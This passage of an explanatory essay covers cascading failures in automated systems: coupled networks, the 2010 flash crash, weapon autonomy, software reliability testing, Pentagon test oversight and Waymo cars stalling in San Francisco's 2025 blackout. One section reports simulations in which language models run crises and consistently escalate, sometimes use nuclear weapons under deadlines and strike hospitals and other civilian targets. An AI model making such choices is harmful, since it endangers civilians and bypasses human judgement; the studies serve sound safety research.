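If a single network averages four links per station, losing 38 per cent of its stations leaves about 55 per cent working, and losing 39 per cent leaves about 54. In a coupled pair of such networks, losing 38 per cent leaves about 37 per cent working, but losing 39 per cent leaves none. The 2020 review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* contrasts this abrupt collapse with the gradual decline of isolated networks. Results from testing the pair up to 38 per cent would not have warned an operator of the collapse at 39.

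Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few hubs with very many links helps a single network withstand random failures but makes coupled networks more vulnerable to them. Most random failures in a single network miss the hubs, but when networks are coupled, a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected computer in the other.

Later work qualified this result. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed in 2010 that the collapse becomes gradual again if enough stations can run without a partner. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017) belongs to a line of work on models whose nodes have several suppliers and can lose some before they stop. Korkali and colleagues challenged the result more seriously in 2017 by replacing the abstract rules with the physics of power flow and allowing the communication network to help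 operators respond during a cascade. In all but the most extreme version of their model, more coupling made the system safer. The original paper therefore shows that abrupt collapse is possible, but not that connecting a grid to smarter controls makes blackouts worse.

### The flash crash

The stock market offers an unusually well-documented case of automated systems interacting, because exchanges record every trade. On 6 May 2010 the main American share indices, already down more than 4 per cent that day, fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. Staff at the two market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The figures below come from their summary, as edited in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

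At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The program followed a simple rule and used no machine learning. It sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the company had earlier taken over five hours to sell that many contracts using a mixture of manual trading and more careful programs.

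The first buyers were mostly high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. By 2.41 they had about 3,300 contracts more than they wanted to keep, so they started selling too. Their selling increased the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. The price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. This was sensible for them, but it spread the fall to the stock market.

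With few outside buyers left, the high-frequency traders sold to each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The selling program registered this as a busy market, although the value of waiting offers to buy had dropped to less than 1 per cent of its morning level. The price fell another 1.7 per cent in those 15 seconds.

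At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and when trading resumed the price steadied and then rose, even though the selling program carried on until about 2:51. The program's rule had helped to drive the market down, but it did no visible harm once there were enough buyers.

A second crisis started in individual shares at about the same time. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check for bad data. Each pause was prudent, but the paused firms also stopped buying, and many paused together. Some sell orders met only placeholder offers that nobody had expected to be used. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled them that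 evening. Unlike these separate pauses, which removed buyers, the halt across the whole futures market had given buyers time to return.

People still argue about the cause. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. In a later version of the study, they found that these firms' programs kept trading in their usual pattern as prices fell. The *New York Times*, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010), interpreted the regulators' report as showing that market manipulation did not cause the plunge. In 2015, however, American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market that day, and he pleaded guilty the next year. Scharre notes that independent researchers tend to point to several causes.

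The five-second halt also deserves only part of the credit. FIA, a futures industry association, reported regulators' figures showing that the gap between buying and selling prices returned to normal quickly after the halt, but the number of waiting orders did not. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the halt had worked well but could be too short if a big news event were moving the market.

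### The time before someone intervenes

Five seconds was enough because the exchange's software detected the problem at once and could stop everybody. Scharre's account of weapons centers on this interval. He defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do between starting to go wrong and the point when a person can correct it. This depends on the harm in each wrong strike, the speed of the strikes, the time until someone steps in, the ammunition on board and the area the weapon can reach. An army must also allow for a single fault causing failures in every unit that runs the same software.

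He compares anti-radar weapons that could share a sensor and a targeting program. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has chosen. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering weapon, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the shared program mistook a civilian object for a radar, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long as the HARM to find one. But it carries a single warhead, so it could make only one such mistake. A hypothetical drone with several missiles and no radio link could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles. If the drone had to ask a person before each shot, that person could stop it before or after the first wrong strike.

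Scharre's evidence that people do limit the damage comes partly from the Patriot. Nine days before it shot down the American fighter, another battery destroyed a British Tornado and killed its crew. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had failed, and the operator approved the shot. An Army investigation blamed a culture of "trusting the system without question". Human approval did not prevent the first shootdown, but commanders afterwards put the batteries on standby. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous version might have gone on shooting down friendly aircraft for the same reason, which is plausible, though nobody can check it. Patriots hit friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements during that invasion, which is an alarming rate, although the risk to any one flight was very low because allied aircraft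 flew 41,000 sorties.

A person can help only if they have time to understand what is going wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island were present throughout but needed over two hours to find the open valve. Scharre accepts this and compares someone supervising very fast software to an inattentive driver with a hand near the wheel. The flash crash suggests an addition to his argument, because the most effective intervention that afternoon was automatic. An army could program its weapons to stop automatically after a set number of shots or minutes. But an automatic stop can also cause harm, as the second crisis in shares showed, and a defensive battery that stops may leave a town unprotected.

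An army can put limits of this kind on its own weapons but not on the enemy's. Regulators can pause all trading on an exchange, but in war, Scharre writes, nobody can call "time out". Opponents hide their software from each other, so neither can test how the two will interact, and each has a reason to exploit any behaviour it can predict. The cascade arithmetic also applies here. If two border forces each answer a hostile act with slightly less than they received, an incident fades, but it grows if they answer with slightly more. The people who chose either setting might think it proportionate.

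The best-known escape from such a spiral depended on a duty officer doubting a warning. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles on their way. The officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. Petrov used general knowledge about wars and people that the warning system lacked.

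### Crises run with language models

Language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, have much of that knowledge, at least in theory. Armed forces are testing them for planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American contracts for this work, including Thunderforge, a pilot that uses language models for wargaming and for drafting plans under human supervision. Researchers have responded by simulating crises in which the models make the decisions.

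An early example was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues. Copies of the same model ran eight imaginary countries, choosing from a list of actions each turn, and the researchers scored how far each choice escalated the conflict. All five models tested escalated to some extent, and the timing was hard to predict. Those models are now several generations old, so the study matters mainly for its method, which others have reused.

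In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against each other in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options between surrender and all-out nuclear war, which Payne described in words without numbering them. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew.

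According to Payne, no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and at most the models reduced the level of violence. Threats produced counter-escalation more often than compliance. Full-scale nuclear attack was rare but happened. When both sides had a record of doing what they announced, conflict sped up. Under much of deterrence theory, the opposite should happen, because a believable threat is supposed to make an opponent stop.

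The effect of deadlines is the finding most relevant to prediction. When the scenario had no time limit, Claude won all its games against other models and GPT-5.2 won none. With a time limit, Claude won 33 per cent and GPT-5.2 won 75 per cent. Payne describes one model as passive in open-ended games but ready to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. Someone who had tested that model only without a deadline would have wrongly expected it to stay passive. The percentages are based on only 12 games per model, so the exact figures are not reliable, but the reversal between the two models is hard to dismiss.

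Drinkall's study bears more directly on civilians because it counts the targets the models chose to bomb. It adapts Rivera and colleagues' design to an air war. Six unnamed countries, all run by the same model, each took up to three actions per turn for 14 turns. The 30 available actions included five kinds of strike on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as power stations and bridges, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models, ten times in each of three regions. He estimated the deaths from each kind of civilian or dual-use strike by averaging the tolls of three real attacks of that kind, which gave 5 deaths for a bridge and 210 for a hospital.

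| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The choice of model mattered more than the region. For the number of civilian strikes, only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically clear. Across all three models, the expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall argues that single-question tests would miss this rise. That seems right, although the study has no single-question comparison and can't show whether the models were responding to each other's attacks or to the length of the war.

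A run allows up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA chose a civilian target less than 2 per cent of the time. Random choices would have produced about 42 civilian strikes per run. The models were avoiding these targets, but even a low rate per decision led to a strike on civilians in many of the runs. An officer who checked 20 of a model's recommendations might well find nothing wrong.

Half the options on the menu were strikes, and Drinkall concedes that this may have encouraged violence. He also had no human players for comparison. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, and he describes the models as significantly more aggressive. All the models in these simulations were general-purpose products that newer ones have since replaced, and a military version might be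 trained differently.

Even if a model's choices perfectly matched those of human players, they would be weak evidence of how a government would act. A model that chooses war in a simulation loses no soldiers and faces no voters, and it may be imitating the novels and strategy books in its training data, where crises tend to escalate because that makes a story. A government's decisions also involve ministries that disagree, allies who object and officers who delay. Those people may reject a bad recommendation, or accept it because of automation bias. Neither simulation included them, so in Drinkall's runs a strike on a hospital went ahead as soon as the model chose it.

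## How much can testing reveal before a system is used?

Engineers usually test a system in simulation first, then on a closed course or firing range, then in limited use, and they keep monitoring it after release. Each stage is closer to real conditions than the one before, and mistakes do more harm.

Simulation lets engineers test dangerous situations without hurting anyone. They can run a driving program through a million cases of a child running out from behind a parked car, or fly a simulated airliner past an air-defence battery to see whether the battery fires. Simulation is good at finding wrong responses, but only in situations that somebody thought to include. Software that copes with clean computer-drawn images may also fail with a real camera in drizzle.

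A track or range adds real cameras, brakes and radio links, so engineers may learn that glare blinds a sensor or that a hill cuts off the signal. But staff have to set up every scene, and each run takes time. In limited use, a company might put a few dozen cars in one district with trained drivers at the wheel, or an army might give a new drone to a single unit. The system then encounters things nobody arranged, such as a parade or a mattress on the road. The results are harder to interpret, because when a driver takes over to prevent a crash, engineers must work out what the car would have done. A trial with a few dozen cars also can't show how several hundred would affect a city during a power cut.

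Only monitoring after release covers the whole fleet over several years. It records failures, some of which have already hurt people, and it depends on someone noticing them. Police and insurers hear about most serious road crashes, but after an air strike there may be nobody to report that the building was a home, and the army may record the strike as a success.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has the same probability of failing, p, each time someone uses it, and one use doesn't affect the next. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean run became surprising. They usually draw the line at 5 per cent:

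(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A system that passes 1,000 tests could still fail 0.3 per cent of the time, or about 30 times in 10,000 uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests alone can't show that. If an officer checks 20 recommendations and finds nothing wrong, the upper bound is about 14 per cent.

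Testers can also use the rule to plan how many trials to run. They need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total to support the same claim.

### Millions of miles, billions of hours

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive that far without a single death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance.

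Showing that the cars are better takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20 per cent below the human one, they would need about 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference. A 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion. The human death rate used for comparison also changes, and had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Lesser harms are easier to measure because they happen more often, and 65 million miles would be enough to detect a 20 per cent improvement in reported crashes.

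When Kalra and Paddock wrote, no known fleet had as many as 100 cars. Companies now operate much larger fleets, so the estimates of how many years testing would take are out of date. The estimates of how many miles are needed still follow from the statistics, although the human death rate used in them needs updating.

The calculation takes into account only how far a car has driven. A post on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), objects that nobody would build a car without extensive precautions, so miles driven safely should add to the confidence people already have. As a simplified example, suppose a car is either as safe as human drivers or ten times deadlier. Engineers who start out 90 per cent sure that it is as safe would be about 99 per cent sure after 27.5 million miles without a death, a tenth of Kalra and Paddock's distance. If they started at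 50 per cent, they would end at about 94 per cent. The example leaves out a car that is only slightly worse than a human driver, which is much harder to detect. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

Aircraft software has to meet a far stricter standard. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait over a million years on average to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

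As programmers fix the faults they find in a program, the rare ones remain, and testing is worst at finding those. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to project how quickly programs improve with repairs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would make the program reliable enough, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of running.

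Measuring reliability can still be useful despite these results. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testers could prove even such extreme reliability for a system that acts seldom and takes little time to test. If it handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one worthwhile case, though probably not in all. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability. Those levels may be enough for some uses. An army that would accept one wrong recommendation in 1,000 needs only about 3,000 trials without an error, provided that the trials resemble the war it will fight.

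### Why the rule is too generous

The rule of three assumes that testers draw their cases at random from real use, which they almost never do. Shaya's radar network failed on most images from new places, and no number of extra tests on images from familiar places would have revealed that.

Trials are also easy to miscount. A thousand taxis that each drive for a day without trouble provide 1,000 trials of ordinary driving, but only one trial of that day's weather and none of a power cut. The rule also doesn't account for common-cause failures, in which a fault in the taxis' shared software makes many of them fail at once.

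Using different software for each copy helps less than one might hope. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. Each version failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, but several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People evidently make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Testers can easily miss these joint failures, because if two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing will probably not show it.

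Software also changes after testing, and strictly speaking, each update resets the count of clean trials to zero because the earlier trials tested a different program. In practice, engineers rerun their old tests, which shows whether known faults have returned but reveals little about new ones. Retraining a neural network is an especially hard update to check, since it can change the network's output for any input.

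War provides few trials. Even if the Patriot batteries had hit no friendly aircraft in their 11 engagements in Iraq, the upper bound on the rate of such mistakes would have been 24 per cent. Browne and Bailey note that combat data are scarce and expensive, which pushes developers towards simulated data that may not match reality. An enemy who studies the system will also choose the inputs most likely to fool it, so there may be no fixed failure rate to estimate. Drones have one advantage in testing, which is that they carry no crew. A report from the think tank CNAS (2025) points out that the risk to life is therefore different from that of testing a crewed aircraft, and recommends adapting safety rules to make testing more efficient.

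### Other ways to gain confidence

Operators can restrict a system to conditions like those in which it was tested. A company can keep its driverless taxis out of snow and off fast roads, and a navy can set a gun to fire automatically only where there are no airliners. Such limits are probably the most useful safety method for trained systems, because they address distribution shift without requiring anyone to explain how the network works. They depend on engineers knowing which conditions matter, someone noticing when those conditions change, and the system having a safe fallback if, for example, fog comes down halfway through a journey. If a company's limits cover weather, speed and type of road but don't require working traffic lights, they won't keep its taxis off the road during a power cut. In war, a commander short of weapons may ignore the limits.

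Testers can also look for difficult situations instead of waiting for them. Ten conditions, such as light, rain and traffic, with five settings each make nearly 10 million combinations, but a few dozen tests can cover every pair of settings at least once. This works well when faults come from two conditions acting together and the testers have chosen the right ten conditions. But unless testers know how often each scenario occurs in use, they can infer very little about a system's failure rate from its passing a set of hard scenarios.

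ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, addresses hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, while a companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. For example, an automatic braking system may mistake the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle and brake hard in front of a lorry. ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep because the car seems able to drive itself. It classifies situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, then redesign the system or restrict its use. They also search for unknown hazards until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

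That argument assumes that testers can learn something about the remaining hazards from their search so far. The rule of three applies to new hazards as well as to crashes. If the last 100,000 kilometres of test driving turned up no new hazard, a fleet that drives a million kilometres a day could still meet up to 30 new hazards a day.

In formal verification, engineers write down what a program must never do and prove mathematically that it never will, whatever the input, so they don't have to rely on a sample of test cases. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that this is manageable only if the system was designed for it from the start. Large neural networks are not designed this way, so engineers tend to verify only the conventional program around them. The proof also assumes that the engineers wrote down the right requirement. For example, a proof that a driverless taxi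 always stops at a dead traffic light would remain valid even if hundreds of stopped taxis blocked a city.

A runtime monitor is a second program that checks the first during use and triggers the fallback when something looks wrong. Suppose the main system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 uses and the monitor misses one error in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through once in 100,000 uses. If both depend on the same camera and fog obscures its view, the rate may be close to one in 1,000. Knight and Leveson's result is a reason to expect a rate worse than one in 100,000. A monitor also needs enough time to act and something safe to switch to, and if it raises too many false alarms, its users will probably turn it off.

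A safety case brings the evidence together in a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Each step includes its supporting evidence, so a critic can see which claims depend on which tests. British regulators have long asked for safety cases from nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write it and those who challenge it. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe after many years of flying.

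### American military practice

Browne and Bailey worry about the same kind of complacency over AI and propose adding five requirements to the military's usual readiness scale. Besides the alignment check, a system would need evidence from varied tests, oversight after deployment, suitable data and trained operators. For example, a drone trained on summer images would get a low data grade for winter. Commanders could still deploy a system that fell short if the need was urgent, knowing which requirements it had not met.

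The framework doesn't set pass marks. Browne and Bailey write that whether a 5 per cent error rate is tolerable depends partly on whether the system controls a weapon or only makes recommendations. A system that only makes recommendations may be less safe than it sounds, because people tend to trust automated advice too much (automation bias). Browne and Bailey also admit that a model may need thousands of simulated sorties, which takes time and money.

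American rules already require much of this. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, in which complete systems are tried out in realistic conditions. Testers must hold back a set of data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. They must also account for the fact that training twice on the same data can produce different models. Each program needs a plan for spotting changes in design or surroundings that call for new tests. Testers must help to detect drift in the data and support ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version. They also evaluate whether users can tell when the system is outside its tested conditions. If testers followed the whole manual, they would address many of the weaknesses in the rule of three.

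However, the manual as issued doesn't apply to generative AI, the family that includes language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The department promises to cover them once test procedures mature. The manual's paragraph on system safety lists harm to users, equipment and other systems as examples, but doesn't mention bystanders. Other rules, including a directive on autonomous weapons and the legal review of new weapons, do concern civilians. The department followed the manual with the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers the earlier tests done while engineers are still building a system, and a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025).

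The office that oversees operational testing shrank while the guidance grew. Congress created the office in the 1980s after criticism that weapons were less safe and effective than the Pentagon claimed. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to it, and his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), described the functions being cut as redundant, non-essential and not required by law. The order reduced authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

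The office oversaw 265 programs in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in the next. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. In February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route to service. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. It saw a risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but did not identify a case where this had happened. Mark Cancian, a defence analyst who used to work with the office, said in t3n's *Auf die Hälfte reduziert* (2025) that he did not expect the military to go from effective to ineffective, but thought some problems might now go unnoticed until combat.

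Hegseth has defended the general policy. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, meaning that troops are safer with an imperfect weapon now than with a perfect one that arrives too late. An AI strategy from January 2026 is meant to shorten development, remove internal approval barriers and deploy AI agents for battle management, according to DefenseMirror's *U.S. War Department Launches Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Such agents usually rely on language models, which the 2024 manual does not cover.

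The argument for fielding weapons quickly has some merit, because delay also leads to deaths, and limited use reveals faults that tests on a range cannot. But the argument is based on the risks to a military's own soldiers, who may benefit from getting a weapon early, while people living near its targets bear some of the same risk and may get nothing in return.

On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon's testing office removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Outside engineers can no longer use them to check whether a weapon's tests resembled its use. The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into a picture of American weaknesses. That fear is reasonable, since anyone who knows how a detector fails can exploit the failure.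 But the law requires the office to publish the reports it sends to Congress, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The office could have withheld just the sensitive passages.

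## What happened when automated vehicles and traffic systems met an emergency?

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had hundreds of cars in the affected area. By evening some stood at junctions under dead traffic lights with their hazard lights on, and one had held up an ambulance. Waymo and the city both described the day in filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, a state body that regulates driverless-taxi services, so their accounts can be checked against each other.

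### The blackout, hour by hour

The power began to fail at about 1.09 p.m., and the outage peaked about two hours later, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, the American rule that everyone stops and then crosses in turn. In some cases the car also requests confirmation from a human remote assistant that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the fire, says the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. It adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

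Waymo (2026) reports in its filing that the trouble began at about 5 p.m., when requests from its cars rose far above their usual level and staff took longer to answer. The sun had set a few minutes earlier, which may have made the junctions harder for the software to interpret, though Waymo doesn't mention this in the filing. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were and added to the jam. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots. One of its managers later told a city hearing, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, that the company had waited partly so that passengers could finish their trips.

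The city's records show problems starting earlier and ending later. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, begins its account at 2.20 p.m., when the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking the road. They had to move it to let other crews through.

At 5.14 p.m. dispatchers sent an ambulance to an address near 7th Street, and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline at 5.28 and again at 5.55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Meanwhile another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building near Grant Avenue. At 5.53 a dispatcher was still on hold about that car. The city had first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area 21 minutes earlier.

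Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. They were also handling about 40 per cent more emergency calls than on an average day. Most of those emergency calls had nothing to do with robotaxis, but each call to Waymo left one fewer dispatcher to answer them.

SFMTA found 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Seven involved cars blocking the city's buses and trams, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The reports were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because cars that had already stopped were still in the road. SFMTA concedes that it cannot use its records to cleanly separate the harm caused by the cars from the harm caused by the blackout.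 It also thinks the reports are an undercount, because drivers and firefighters were too busy with more urgent work to log every stalled taxi.

### How many cars stopped?

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area for at least part of the time, and the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to Waymo's filing. That is an average of just under two stops per car, though some cars may have had none and others several. A summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both give roughly 1,500 to 1,600 as the number of stalled robotaxis. The filing shows that this figure is the number of stops, as a Waymo spokesperson also told The Voice of San Francisco after the hearing.

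More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to go and fetch the car. SFCTA counts at least 63 of these retrievals, while Waymo told KQED there were 62. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency crews moved, but the city documented at least four such incidents.

Neither total measures the disruption well. The 1,593 stops include cars caught in ordinary congestion, so they overstate how many blocked a dark junction. The 63 retrievals include cars parked out of the way, but leave out any car that blocked a junction for ten minutes and then drove off. The length and location of each stop would show how much the cars disrupted traffic. Waymo has given those details to the commission but claims they are confidential, and the city has not seen them.

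### How a queue gets out of hand

A simple calculation shows how a precaution for single cars can fail for a fleet. Waymo told the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants, and KQED reports that they served some 3,000 cars across the country. Suppose, purely for illustration, that all 70 are at their desks and that each request takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 140 requests a minute. If cars send 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute and reaches 600 after ten minutes. The next car to ask must then wait for the 600 requests ahead of it:

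600 ÷ 140 ≈ 4.3 minutes

| Requests per minute (illustrative) | Backlog after ten minutes | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 200 | 1.4 minutes |
| 200 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |
| 300 | 1,600 | 11.4 minutes |

Waiting times stay short until requests are close to the limit of 140 a minute. If requests arrive at random and the time to answer them varies, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about three seconds at 130 requests a minute and nearly a minute at 139. Above 140, the wait grows for as long as the surge lasts. A manager who looked only at waiting times on a busy day, with 130 requests a minute, would think the staff had plenty of spare capacity. Recovery is also slow. If requests fell to 100 a minute after the surge, the staff would reduce the backlog by only 40 a minute and would need 15 minutes to clear 600 requests.

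The real surge must have looked different, because 829 cars could not keep sending 200 requests a minute once most of them were waiting. Even if the fleet made all 7,000 crossings between noon and 5.55 p.m., it would have averaged about 20 a minute, which 70 people could easily handle at 30 seconds per request. The requests may have come in bursts, or cars may have sent several for the same junction. Many of the 70 may have been off duty or busy with other cities, or each answer may have taken far longer than 30 seconds. Waymo's filing gives neither the number of requests nor the time taken to answer them.

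A robotaxi stopped in the road can also be difficult for the next one to handle, and that one may then stop too. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and argued that remote assistance may struggle to clear them if it treats each car as independent. Someone may have to move one particular car before any of the others can leave.

Waymo has since changed the software so that staff can mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo director told the hearing that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An alert now also warns the company when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. Reducing requests works better than hiring more staff, since no company will keep enough idle staff for a day like this. But it removes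 the human check at some junctions where the software used to request one, and only the cars' later record can show whether they cross those junctions as safely without it.

### Unpredictable, or unplanned for?

Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge", with some justification. Nobody could have predicted the date, and the electricity company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. The cars also coped for much of the afternoon, so someone watching at 4 p.m. might reasonably have expected them to continue doing so.

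The overload was much easier to foresee. Waymo had written the rules for dark signals and for asking permission, and it knew how many cars and assistants it had. It could have worked out what would happen if a few hundred cars asked at once without knowing anything about substations or fires. The company admits as much in its blog post, writing that it is now refining the checks to match its "current scale".

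The City and County of San Francisco's August 2023 presentation, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, had also warned of growing interference with fire crews and concluded that driverless cars were not ready to scale up in the city. On 8 June 2025, while the city's emergency centre was active, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response. According to SFMTA, Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. Six months later, he had to contact the company directly again.

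SFMTA wants state regulators to give cities more influence over these companies, so it has a reason to describe the failure as avoidable. But its argument is hard to rebut, because San Francisco has planned for a major earthquake for years, and an earthquake would bring dark traffic signals, fires and blocked roads all at once, perhaps with the mobile network down as well. A federal regulator made a similar point in a July 2026 letter quoted by Entrepreneur: "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'."

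*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposed asking whether any available and diligent method could have predicted a harm. By that standard, a planner could have predicted the overload and expected some ambulance to meet a stalled car, though not what would happen to a particular ambulance. The disruption during the blackout was therefore mostly a failure of planning. Waymo seemed slow to accept this. In January 2026 it told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for new rules to address, and in March it apologised to the city.

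Human drivers also struggled that evening, and police had to direct traffic by hand, but human drivers do not all depend on the same 70 people. Waymo's competitor Tesla (2026) told the commission that its own ride-hailing cars, which have a driver to supervise the software, completed all their trips that day without interruption. This is a rival's claim, and it doesn't show how a driverless Tesla would have fared. It does highlight that the stalled cars had no driver who could see a firefighter waving and pull over without asking anybody.

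### Crowds, floods and roadworks

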